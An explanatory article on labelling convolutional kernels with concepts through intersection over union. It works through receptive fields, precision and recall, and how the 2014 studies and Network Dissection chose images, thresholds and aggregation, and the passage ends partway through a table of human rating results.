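# Scoring convolutional kernels for human concepts with intersection over union

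## Kernels, activation maps, concept masks and intersection over union

A convolutional neural network is a program, mostly used on images, that passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer applies many small filters. A kernel is one of these filters together with the one channel of output it produces. Researchers also call it a unit, filter or neuron. Training on examples adjusts the numbers in the filters until the network does its task well. Engineers don't choose what each kernel responds to, so researchers have to find out after training.

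One way to find out what a kernel detects is to run the trained network on a probe dataset, a collection of images in which people have marked concepts such as lamp, grass or wheel pixel by pixel. For each kernel, researchers compare the regions where it responds strongly with the regions marked "lamp", and if the two overlap enough, they label the kernel a lamp detector. They usually measure overlap with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

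Such labels help to describe what a network has learned. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its training data held no object labels, but one of its kernels responded to airplanes. Labels also let researchers compare networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, gave each kernel one IoU score per concept over a whole dataset, called that score "comparable across networks", and counted how many distinct concepts each layer could detect. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, state the aim of labeling more exactly. They write that a label should approximate, in terms a person can understand, the function from an input to the kernel's activation. A reader should therefore be able to tell from the label which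 inputs produce a high activation and which do not.

### What a kernel computes

A kernel is a small grid of weights, three by three for instance, that slides across the input. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). For example, a three-by-three kernel with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right responds to vertical edges that go from dark to light, from left to right. Over a patch of even grey, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch with pixel values of 0 in the left column and 10 in the right, the sum is 30.

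A colour image has three channels, so a kernel in the first layer has three grids of weights, one for each channel, and adds their results. Deeper kernels do the same with the outputs of the previous layer, using one grid for each incoming channel. The network then adds a constant and usually replaces negative totals with zero. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) includes this last step in its description of how a layer produces its output.

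The kernel applies the same weights at every position, so its output for one image is a grid of values, one per position, called the activation map. General definitions of a "neuron" fit this grid badly. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for example, defines a neuron's representation as a function from an input to one activation value, but adds that in a convolutional network the output is a two-dimensional map. Taking the map's peak or average reduces it to a single number, but loses the information about where in the image the response occurred.

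The map is often much smaller than the image. If the input is i values wide, the kernel k wide, the border of added zeros p wide on each side, and the kernel moves s values at a time (the stride), then Dumoulin and Visin give the width of the output as

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Pooling layers, which commonly keep only the largest value in each small window, follow the same formula with p = 0. AlexNet, an early and much-studied network, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. Its conv1 maps are 55 values wide. A pooling window three wide that moves two at a time leaves (55 − 3)/2 + 1 = 27, and a later one leaves 13. By conv5, according to Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, the layer has 256 kernels and each of them yields a map of 13 by 13.

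### From a coarse map to a mask

Thirteen by thirteen makes 169 values, for an image of some 50,000 pixels. To say which pixels a value stands for, one needs the idea of a receptive field: the region of the input image that can affect the value at a given position of the map. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width. Each layer adds its own kernel width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it, and at the end one adds 1. For AlexNet up to conv5 this comes to

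10 + 8 + 32 + 16 + 32 + 32 + 32 + 1 = 163 pixels.

The centres of neighbouring receptive fields lie 16 pixels apart, because the strides up to that point are 4, 2 and 2. (The figure of 195 pixels that one often meets for AlexNet belongs to the pooling layer after conv5, where the centres are 32 pixels apart.)

A field 163 pixels wide covers most of the image, but the pixels near its middle affect the activation much more than those at its edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence within the field approaches a bell curve, and that only a fraction of the field has a real effect. Zhou and colleagues measured the size of this effective region by taking the images that most strongly activated a kernel, covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 different places in each, and recording how much the activation changed.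 In the pooling layer after conv5 of their scene network, the effective field was 72 pixels wide on average, with a spread of 20, against the theoretical 195, which makes it about a seventh of the theoretical area. This supports treating a position in the activation map as describing the middle of its receptive field, though only roughly, since 72 pixels is still several times the distance between neighbouring positions.

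People label concepts pixel by pixel, so the activation map must be enlarged to the size of the labels before the two can be compared. Bau and colleagues placed each value at the centre of its receptive field and filled in the pixels between by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the nearest values on the grid. The enlarged map has as many pixels as the photograph but no more detail than the original 13 by 13 grid.

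A threshold turns the enlarged map into a region. Activations have no natural unit, and a value of 20 may be routine for one kernel and exceptional for another, so researchers usually set a separate threshold for each kernel, often at the value that 0.5% of its activations over the dataset exceed. The pixels where the enlarged map is above the threshold form the activation mask, and the kernel "fires" on these pixels. The pixels labeled with a concept form the concept mask. People usually draw this mask, but Bau and colleagues (2020) took theirs from a second network trained to segment images, so a mismatch between the two masks can also come from an error in the concept mask.

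### Precision, recall and IoU

Lay the two masks over each other and every pixel falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a pixel where the kernel fires and the concept is present. On a false positive (FP) the kernel fires without the concept, and on a false negative (FN) the concept is there but the kernel stays below its threshold. The remaining pixels, true negatives, lie outside both masks. From the counts follow

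precision = TP / (TP + FP),
recall = TP / (TP + FN),
IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

Precision is the share of the kernel's firing that falls on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept on which the kernel fires. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the concept as a prediction of the firing, but IoU is the same either way. None of the three formulas counts true negatives, such as the large areas of sky or wall where the kernel correctly does not fire. This is why overlap scores are so much lower than the accuracy figures familiar from image classification.

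The three measures are tied together. Turn the first two fractions upside down and add them:

1/precision + 1/recall = (TP + FP)/TP + (TP + FN)/TP = (TP + FP + FN)/TP + 1.

The fraction on the right is 1/IoU, so

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1.

*Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of measures for data quality in medical AI, gives the same relation in another form, IoU = F1/(2 − F1), where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

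Suppose a kernel fires on 30 pixels of an image, the concept covers 40, and the two masks share 28. Then TP = 28, FP = 2 and FN = 12, and the union has 42 pixels. Precision is 28/30 = 0.93, recall is 28/40 = 0.70, and IoU is 28/42 = 0.67. These values satisfy the identity 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1, since 42/28 = 1.5 and 1.071 + 1.429 − 1 = 1.5.

IoU can never exceed the lower of precision and recall, which is its main advantage. If the kernel fired on only one pixel, inside the concept, precision would be perfect but IoU would be 1/40. If it fired on all 100 pixels of the image, recall would be perfect but IoU would be 0.40, the share of the image that the concept covers. (That share, whether of pixels or of images, is the concept's base rate.) But you can't tell from IoU alone which kind of error the kernel made. If the sizes of the two masks in the worked image were swapped, so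 that the kernel fired on 40 pixels and the concept covered 30, IoU would still be 0.67, but the main error would be that the kernel extends beyond the object rather than that it misses part of it.

The size of an object also affects how sensitive IoU is to small errors. *Metric Hub* warns that even one pixel has a high impact in small structures, and *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* illustrates this with two predictions that differ in a single pixel. The problem is worse for kernels because the smallest step on the activation map is far larger than a pixel. If one active position on a conv5 map covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, and the patch fully contains a lamp of 10 by 10, the IoU is 100/256, or 0.39. A higher score is hardly possible on a grid that coarse.

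### Four choices behind every score

Anyone who scores kernels with this formula still has to make four decisions. The numbers below come from the worked image and a second image, where the concept is absent but the kernel still fires on 30 pixels.

1. Image selection: which images enter the score? It may be all of them, those that contain the concept, or those on which the kernel responds most strongly. Over both images the masks share 28 pixels and cover 42 + 30 = 72, which gives 0.39. Leave out the image without the concept and the score is 0.67 again.
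2. Activation threshold: above what value does the kernel count as firing? Bau and colleagues used the top 0.5% of activations in 2017 and the top 1% in 2020. A lower threshold makes the activation mask larger, so recall can only rise or stay put, while precision may go either way and often falls.
3. Aggregation: does one add up the pixels of all images before dividing (pooled IoU), or compute an IoU for each image and average afterwards (per-image IoU)? The two images give 0.39 pooled and 0.33 averaged.
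4. Cutoff: how high must the score be before one calls the kernel a concept detector? *Network Dissection* asks for an IoU above 0.04. In object detection, as *Metric Hub* notes, a common threshold is 0.5. The kernel in the example passes the low bar in every variant, and passes the high one only if the second image stays out.

The kernel was the same for the scores of 0.67 and 0.33. Scores in image segmentation generally also depend on how they are computed, and *From Formulas to Protocols* (Pang and Zhao, 2026) treats the threshold and the point of aggregation as parts of a measure's definition. Averaging before dividing can give a different result from dividing before averaging, so the point of aggregation can change scores and even the ranking of the methods compared. Oikarinen and colleagues list more choices, which apply to explanations of units in any kind of network: the measure,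 the source of the concept labels, the probe dataset, and whether to score whole inputs or smaller pieces such as pixels. Pixelwise IoU specifies the measure and the pieces, but the labels and the dataset must still be chosen and can also change a score.

### The right pixels and the right images

The second image in the example shows the difference between localisation and selectivity across images, which a single number tends to obscure. A kernel localises a concept if it fires on the right pixels in an image that shows the concept, and it is selective if it fires only when the concept is present. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) treated these as separate tasks. They segmented the concept in one and detected whether it occurs anywhere in the image in the other, for which they averaged each activation map into a single number.

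A kernel can be much better at detecting that a concept is present in an image than at marking out its pixels. Bau and colleagues' airplane kernel, number 150 in the last convolutional layer of their scene network, reached an IoU of only 9.0% with the airplane regions in scene photographs. They then used a simple threshold on the peak of its activation map to separate the two airplane classes of ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, from the other classes. This gave 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else, so guessing would give 50%. The two figures come from different images, so they are not strictly comparable. Both could be true of a kernel that fired reliably on the nose of an airplane and nowhere else, because it would miss most of the airplane's pixels but still distinguish airplanes from cars.

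The reverse failure occurs when a kernel covers the concept well whenever it appears but also fires on many other things. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports a dense-layer neuron labelled "snowy mountain" that responds to 95% of images of snowy mountains but also to 52.57% of other images. A dense-layer neuron yields one number per image, so this example concerns only selectivity. With equal numbers of both kinds of image, about 64% of those the neuron responds to would show a snowy mountain. If snowy mountains made up one image in a hundred, the share would fall below 2%. If this were a convolutional kernel, an IoU computed only on images of snowy mountains would not count its responses to the other images.

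## Scoring from the strongest images and scoring from all detections

Two of the earliest systematic attempts to label kernels differed in which images they used. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou and colleagues judged each kernel by the 60 images that activated it most strongly, and found a recognisable theme in most kernels. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) counted every peak on a kernel's activation map, however weak, and concluded that even combinations of kernels make poor detectors. Both groups worked mainly with AlexNet, a design from 2012, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. But researchers still rate kernels on only the strongest images, and Oikarinen and colleagues described this in 2025 as perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label.

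Zhou and colleagues compared two networks of the same layout, one trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object categories and the other to sort photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or street. The scene network was given no object labels, but scenes consist largely of objects, so it might have learned to recognise some of them in order to tell the scenes apart. In a first experiment, the researchers removed annotated objects from photographs one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network no longer recognised the scene. In 87% of the bedrooms, the bed was among the objects left. The network as a whole evidently depended on beds, but the experiment didn't show whether any single kernel detected them.

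### Locating what a kernel responds to

People can name what a kernel detects only if they see the right region of each image, and the theoretical receptive field is too large to single out that region. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a smaller region, which they had measured by covering patches of the image (occlusion). They took each kernel's strongest images from a set of 200,000, roughly half of them scenes and half objects. They moved an 11-by-11-pixel patch across each image 3 pixels at a time, which gives about 5,000 altered copies of an image about 225 pixels on each side. Where the patch changed the activation a lot, it must have covered something that the kernel responds to. A map of these changes by patch position is called the image's "discrepancy map".

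The object that activates a kernel appears in a different place in each photograph, so averaging the maps directly would blur them. Zhou and colleagues therefore centered each map on the kernel's peak activation before averaging the maps into one receptive field per kernel. In the first pooling layer of the scene network, the field was 17.8 pixels wide on average, close to the theoretical 19. In conv4 it was 60 pixels, compared with a theoretical 131, and the gap was widest in the pooling layer after conv5. The sizes were nearly the same in the ImageNet network.

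Because the maps come only from the strongest images, the field describes only what produces the kernel's strongest activations. If another cue activates the kernel more weakly in other images, the average won't show it. The patches are also small, so when one covers part of a large object, the rest of the object may keep the kernel active, and the field then looks smaller than it is.

### Sixty images and a bar of 75%

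Zhou and colleagues used the measured fields and the activation maps to cut out the region of each image that activated the kernel. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at the 60 strongest of these segmented images for one kernel at a time. They named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit it. They then assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours, through textures, surfaces and object parts, to objects and whole scenes. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative responses, which workers had to mark as misfits before they could submit the task.

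A kernel's precision is the share of its images that fit the named theme. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 75%, or 45 images out of 60. The lecture slides in Georgia Tech's *What's going on inside deep networks?* show some of the kernels, including "ocean" (93%), "lamps" (84%) and "pool table" (70%, below the threshold). Around 60% of the kernels in each layer met the threshold. More of them responded to colours and simple elements in the early layers, and to objects and scenes in the later layers. This shift was stronger in the scene network.

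For most kernels, then, the strongest images have something in common that a stranger can name. This finding is weaker than the figure of 75% suggests, because the workers chose the name after seeing the images. Suppose 40 of the 60 images show desk lamps and another 15 show ceiling lamps. The name "desk lamp" gives a precision of 67%, and "lamp" gives 92%. A worker can therefore raise a kernel's precision above 75% by choosing a broader word, and the score doesn't penalize breadth. Common concepts also pass the threshold easily. If four fifths of a collection were outdoor photographs, a kernel that fired at random would pass as a detector of "outdoors".

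### The images below the top 60

The larger gap concerns images that the workers never saw. Precision is calculated only over the 60 images that activate the kernel most strongly, so it leaves out any lamps the kernel fails to respond to. If the collection contains 2,000 images with lamps and all of the top 60 show lamps, precision is 100%, even though those 60 are only 3% of the lamp images. It stays at 100% whether the kernel responds to the other 1,940 or to none of them. The several hundred images ranked just below the top 60 could also show anything without changing the precision. Gale, Martin and colleagues later found in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) that a unit can reach a precision of 0.98 when its top 60 images include only 59 of the 1,241 butterflies it is supposed to detect.

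Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) had already made this objection to earlier work in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They pointed out that if the ten strongest images for a kernel all show cats, its response to other cats remains unknown. They borrowed the term "grandmother cell" from neuroscience, where it means a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. A grandmother cell for cats would be a kernel that fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else.

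The main reason not to show people all the images is cost. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from Oikarinen's group, puts the cost at about 600 dollars for a single label on a single unit, with three raters per image. Raters also make mistakes, in about 13% of cases on five units with clear concepts, and at that rate wrong marks far outnumber correct ones when a concept is rare. If 100 images in 10,000 show a lizard, a rater with a 13% error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark about 1,290 others.

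Their remedy was to choose the images unevenly and correct for it afterwards. A cheap image-and-text model first predicts which images show the concept. Raters then see more of the images that should contribute most to the correlation between this prediction and the unit's activation. The final calculation weights each image to correct for its chance of selection, so the result still estimates the correlation over the whole dataset. This method needed about a thirtieth as many images as random selection for the same accuracy. A statistical rule for combining several raters' answers cut the cost by another factor of five. Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of the full comparison from $108,000 to $720.

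### Average precision

Researchers in 2014 had a simpler way to look beyond the strongest images, which was to use photographs that somebody had already annotated. With labels for every image, one can rank all the images by activation and check the whole list. Average precision (AP) summarises such a ranking in one number. Go down the list from the strongest activation, and at each correct item note the precision so far. Add up these values and divide by the number of instances that exist in the dataset:

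AP = (1/N) · Σ (k / r_k),

where N is the number of instances and r_k is the rank at which the k-th correct item appears. An instance that never appears in the list adds nothing to the sum but still counts in N. Suppose a dataset contains five wheels and a kernel produces five detections, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. The precision at these three places is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so AP is 2.75/5 = 0.55. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision values before averaging.) When one ranks whole images, a kernel that fires at random scores about the base rate of the concept, and only a kernel that places every instance above everything else scores 1.

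AP therefore needs no activation threshold, and missed instances lower it. Agrawal and colleagues used AP to search for grandmother cells among the 256 kernels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, taking the peak of each activation map as the kernel's response. They found a few kernels that came close, but for most object classes, several kernels had to fire together to distinguish the class from the others.

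Zhou and colleagues tested their own labels in a similar way, on 8,220 photographs from the SUN database. The photographs show the same 205 kinds of scene as Places but include none of the same images, and annotators had outlined the objects in them. The researchers matched the workers' labels to SUN's categories by hand. In the layer after conv5 of the scene network, they counted 15 kernels for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each for a different type. According to slides from ICLR (2015), where the paper was published, the scene network had a total of 151 object kernels out of 256, against 59 in the ImageNet network. The paper mentions 115 kernels that do not detect objects, which would leave 141, still far more than in the ImageNet network.

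The number of kernels per object correlated more strongly with the object's usefulness than with its frequency. The correlation was 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which the object is the most informative clue, and 0.54 with how often the object appears in SUN.

For some of the labelled kernels, Zhou and colleagues also reported how well the kernel marks out the object. They gave both AP and IoU, the latter under its other name, the Jaccard index:

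| Object | IoU | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 24.6% | 81.1% |
| Building | 14.6% | 47.2% |
| Mountain | 11.3% | 47.6% |
| Sofa | 10.8% | 36.2% |
| Fireplace | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Wardrobe | 4.2% | 12.7% |
| Billiard table | 3.2% | 42.6% |
| Washing machine | 3.2% | 34.4% |

Zhou and colleagues called the performance of many units "very high", which is true of the bed unit but hardly of the wardrobe unit. IoU and AP also rank the units differently, with the billiard table unit having a lower IoU than the wardrobe unit but more than three times its AP. This can happen because AP depends only on how the activations rank, while IoU depends on the threshold applied to them. The paper describes that threshold only as "a certain threshold", so we can't tell how much of the low IoU comes from the kernel and how much from the threshold. The test also covers only kernels that workers had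 already labelled with an object, so it checks those labels but doesn't show how many of the remaining kernels detect anything.

### Turning every peak into a detection

Several earlier papers had reported kernels that respond to parts of objects, such as wheels, heads and tails, mostly on the basis of a few images. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues wanted to count these kernels. They took their annotations from PASCAL-Part, a dataset from *Detect What You Can*, for which Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014) had outlined the parts of objects in a standard set of photographs. Gonzalez-Garcia's team drew a box around each outlined part, merged fine distinctions such as front and back wheels, and dropped the tiniest and rarest parts, which left 105 parts from 16 classes of object.

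The set-up favoured the network. It was an AlexNet trained first on ImageNet's categories and then to detect the object classes in question. The researchers showed it only photographs from its own training set, cropped around single objects to leave little background that could cause false alarms. If parts failed to appear under these conditions, an overly strict test would be an unlikely explanation.

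For each kernel, every local maximum of the activation map became a detection, however low its value. The detection started as a square box the size of the receptive field, centred on the peak. It counted as correct if its IoU with the box of a real part was at least 0.4, a criterion from Chen and colleagues. Here IoU only determines whether a detection is correct, a smaller role than it has in a mask-based score. The threshold is fairly loose, since a box of exactly the right size can be shifted sideways by about 43% of its width and still pass. The researchers then removed duplicates, ranked each kernel's detections by activation, and computed AP for each part.

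Almost nothing passed without adjusting the boxes, partly because of geometry. A conv5 kernel in AlexNet has a receptive field 163 pixels wide, and a part that lies wholly inside this square reaches an IoU of 0.4 only if it fills 40% of the area. A square part would have to be at least 103 pixels wide. An ear or a hoof is too small, even if the kernel fires on every one. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore trained a regressor for each pair of kernel and part. It uses the position of the peak and the nine activations around it to predict how far to shift the box and how wide and high to make it. With the best single kernel for each part, mean AP over the 105 parts rose from 6.1% to 19.0%.

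Some of this gain may come from the regressor rather than the kernels. Kernels in the first layer cover only 11 by 11 pixels and respond to edges and colours. Without the regressor they scored zero on large parts, but with it the best of them reached an AP of 43.1% for the torso of a cow and 73.0% for the body of a bottle. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute this to the regressor enlarging the boxes. But the regressor also receives the position of the peak in the crop, and in a crop that contains one cow, the torso is usually in much the same place. A regressor could learn that place from an edge detector that is not specific to cows, so for large parts a high AP is weak evidence that the kernel itself detects the part.

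Different kernels may respond to different versions of a part, so the researchers also searched for the set of kernels whose pooled detections gave the highest AP. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts from random sets, keeps the better ones and recombines them over many rounds. The chosen sets in conv5 had 19 kernels on average and raised mean AP to 24.2%. Pooling all 256 kernels gave only 9.2%, because most of them added false detections.

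Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts had an AP above 30%, the threshold Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used to decide that a part had emerged. Horse torsos (72.3%) and cat heads (59.1%) were among them, while horse ears got 6.6%. Larger parts generally did better, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and AP. When the researchers ignored false alarms and required only that a set of kernels find more than half the instances of a part, 71 parts passed. So for many parts, the network had kernels that fired on the part but also on many other things.

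### Ten images per object class

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then ran their own study with the strongest images. For each of the 256 kernels in conv5 and each of the 16 classes, an annotator saw the ten images of that class with the highest activations and decided whether the highlighted regions covered the same thing in at least seven of them. Two expert annotators split the classes, and on the classes they both judged, they gave the same type of answer 79% of the time. Averaged over the object classes, 7% of the kernels matched a part, 3% matched a kind of background, such as grass, and 10% matched something else, often a colour or a texture. Most of the rest matched nothing the annotators could identify.

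The 7% is an average over classes, so it doesn't imply that 93% of the kernels are unrelated to parts. A kernel that responds only to the ears of cats, for example, has no part to detect in images of buses. If each of the 256 kernels perfectly detected one part of one class, and the kernels were divided evenly among the 16 classes, each class would have 16 such kernels, or 6.25%. The average would also be about 7% if 18 kernels matched parts in all 16 classes and the others never did. The annotators saw some of both patterns. A few kernels responded to wheels on any vehicle, and one responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats.

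It also doesn't contradict the 60% that Zhou and colleagues reported, although the two results seem very different. Their workers could name any theme, including colours, and saw the images from the whole collection that activated the kernel most. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took the strongest images within each class, and for a class that the kernel hardly responds to, even the top ten may activate it only weakly. Where the two studies can be compared more directly, they agree quite well. Zhou and colleagues found more kernels for whole objects in the scene network and more for parts in the ImageNet network. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested a network trained on the same 205 kinds of scene, and its mean AP for parts was 18.1%, against 23.2% for the network trained on ImageNet.

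The effect of the scoring rule is clearest within the second study, where the network stayed the same. The annotators recognised 59 of the 105 parts from the ten strongest images, against 34 under AP, even though the AP scoring used the regressor and the combined kernels. The two lists share 24 parts. Most of the ten parts identified only under AP were whole torsos, for which people preferred words like "belly", or sides of vehicles that are hardly parts at all. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the higher human count to the easier test. The annotators judged only the ten strongest images per class, while AP covers every instance of the part, penalises false alarms and requires a fairly accurate box.

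The rules can even rank two kernels in opposite order. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 images show lamps. The 60 strongest images for kernel A all show lamps, but below them its ranking is no better than chance. Kernel B's list of detections includes 90% of the lamp images, and at every depth of the list two in three images show a lamp. Kernel A passes the 75% threshold with 60 lamp images out of 60, and B fails it with 40. But A's AP is only about 0.05, against 0.60 for B. It is clearer what activates A most strongly, but B is more useful for finding lamps.

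Zhou and colleagues' workers judged each cut-out by eye, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured the overlap of boxes that a regressor had already moved. So neither the 75% threshold nor the count of 34 parts depends on how closely a kernel's activation mask follows the outline of the concept. A year after the second study, *Network Dissection* scored kernels by the overlap between the kernel's activation mask and the concept's mask.

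## Network Dissection: one IoU score over the whole dataset

In 2014, Mechanical Turk workers named each kernel by looking at the images that activated it most strongly. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues automated this job. They fixed a list of about 1,200 concepts in advance, tested how well each kernel marked out each concept in the images, and named the kernel after the concept it marked out best. The method only requires running labelled images through a trained network, so they could apply it to ResNet-152, whose last convolutional layer has 2,048 kernels, as easily as to AlexNet, whose last convolutional layer has 256.

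### Broden, the labelled images

No existing dataset had pixel labels for everything from colours to whole scenes, so Bau and colleagues merged five. They called the result Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". Its concepts fall into six categories:

| Category | Average images per class | Classes | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | computed from the pixels |
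| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Part | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| Object | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |

Most labels outline a region, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, so the concept mask for "striped" covers every pixel of a striped photograph. The colour labels come from a program that assigns each pixel one of eleven common colour names.

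When merging the sources, Bau and colleagues matched synonyms and ignored position words such as "left" and "top". They blocked 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", and dropped every label with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels. A black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black", so a kernel that fires there gains overlap with all three. A word can also occur in more than one category, which probably explains why the classes in the table add up to 1,376 rather than the 1,197 concepts given in the paper.

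### The algorithm

For a kernel k, an image x and a concept c, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the kernel's activation map A_k(x).
2. Pool the values from all positions of all these maps and find the threshold T_k that 0.5% of them exceed, so that P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, with every value anchored at the centre of its receptive field. The result is S_k(x).
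4. Mark the pixels where S_k(x) ≥ T_k. They form the activation mask M_k(x).
5. Compare this mask with the concept mask L_c(x), add up the intersections and the unions over the images, and divide once at the end:

 IoU_{k,c} = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

6. Give the kernel the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.
7. Count the different concepts that the detectors in a layer cover. Bau and colleagues call this number the layer's "unique detectors" and use it as their measure of how interpretable the layer is.

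Each kernel has one threshold for the whole dataset, so it may fire over large regions of a few images or on small spots in many, and in some images it won't fire at all. Overall, every kernel fires on about the same share of positions, even one with no clear preference, so the procedure always finds a highest-scoring concept. Only the IoU cutoff of 0.04 determines whether that label counts. The next section works out how strict this share and the cutoff are.

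The way the map is enlarged also affects the score a little. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code from the same laboratory, comes with a warning that its results differ slightly from the original's because it uses a faster enlargement function.

### Which images enter the sums

The sums in step 5 leave out some images. Annotators didn't outline objects in the texture photographs, so a lamp in one of these photographs has no label, and a kernel's activation on it would be wrongly counted as an error. Bau and colleagues therefore include an image in the score for a concept only if it has at least one label from the concept's category. The score for "lamp" uses every image with a labelled object, whether or not it shows a lamp.

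Suppose a kernel fires in three images. In a bedroom it fires on 300 pixels, the lamp covers 500, and they share 250, so the union is 550. In a kitchen with labelled objects but no lamp it fires on 150 pixels. In a texture photograph without object labels it fires on 400. The IoU for "lamp" excludes the texture photograph because it has no object labels, so the score is 250/(550 + 150) = 0.36. Including the texture photograph would lower it to 0.23, and using the bedroom alone would raise it to 0.45.

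The rule prevents unfair penalties, but as a result a kernel's scores for different categories come from different images. A kernel labelled "striped" was scored for that label only on the texture photographs, which make up a small part of Broden. If it also fires on window blinds and zebras in the scene photographs, its texture score doesn't change. Yet step 6 compares this score directly with the kernel's scores for objects and colours.

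The IoU calculation uses every pixel in an included image, even those that annotators left unlabeled. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released has a setting to ignore pixels with no label in the category, but it is switched off, with the comment that this "does not work that well".

The score is computed over the whole dataset, but readers of these papers often think it uses only the images that activate a kernel most. The figures encourage this by showing each kernel's activation masks on its top three or four images. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), also encourages it by summarising the method as computing the IoU "for the top activated images", just below a formula that sums over the dataset.

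The released code confirms that each IoU score covers the whole dataset. According to a comment in the script, it counts the pixels that kernels and labels share for "EVERY image". A later step calculates the scores and, as described in the script, uses only the file of these counts. The code finds each kernel's maximum activation per image in a separate step.

The difference can be large. Imagine 1,000 images with a lamp of 1,000 pixels in each. A kernel fires in only 100 of them, on 600 lamp pixels and 200 other pixels in each. On those 100 images its IoU is 600/1,200 = 0.50. Over the whole set, the intersections add up to 60,000 and the unions to 1,020,000, so the IoU is 0.06. The kernel's activations stay below the threshold in the other 900 images, but the lamps in them still count towards the union. The pooled score therefore penalises missed instances, which the 2014 precision over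 60 images could not do.

### Detectors and unique detectors

Several kernels in a layer often receive the same label. MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page for conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places, lists six kernels for grass alone, with IoUs from 0.13 down to 0.04. They count as six detectors but only one unique detector. For conv3 of the same design, MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists nine grass kernels. The two layers have almost the same number of detectors, but conv5 covers 64 concepts and conv3 only 38. (The two pages come from different points in training, so the comparison is approximate.)

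Bau and colleagues count concepts, so a layer scores higher when its kernels detect a wider variety of them. But the count doesn't distinguish a grass kernel with an IoU of 0.13 from one with an IoU of 0.04, and it leaves out the remaining 154 kernels in conv5. Some of those may respond to something quite specific that Broden has no word for, or covers only with a broader word. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a kernel for the legs of wooden stools, which would overlap too little with "chair" to pass.

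The released code also contains two counting rules. The code that draws the bar chart for one layer follows the paper and assigns each kernel its single best label. But the sample script for comparing networks finds each kernel's best label in each of the six categories and counts every one that scores above 0.04. A kernel that scores 0.06 for "grass" and 0.05 for "green" then adds to both the object bar and the colour bar. If the published charts were drawn with this script, as its instructions suggest, their totals are somewhat higher than they would be under the paper's definition.

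### Checking the labels with people

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on an AlexNet trained on Places205, the 205-scene collection from the 2014 study. For each kernel, three people had each written a short description after seeing the image patches that activated it most strongly. According to Zhou and colleagues, the test used the most common description or, if all three differed, the one its writer was most confident about. Raters on Mechanical Turk then confirmed or rejected it. Only kernels with a confirmed description counted as interpretable and entered the comparison.

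For each unit tested, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, together with a word or short phrase. They voted on whether the phrase described most of the regions. Phrases from people and from *Network Dissection* appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know which were which.

| Layer | Interpretable kernels | Human phrase approved | *Network Dissection* label approved |
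|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
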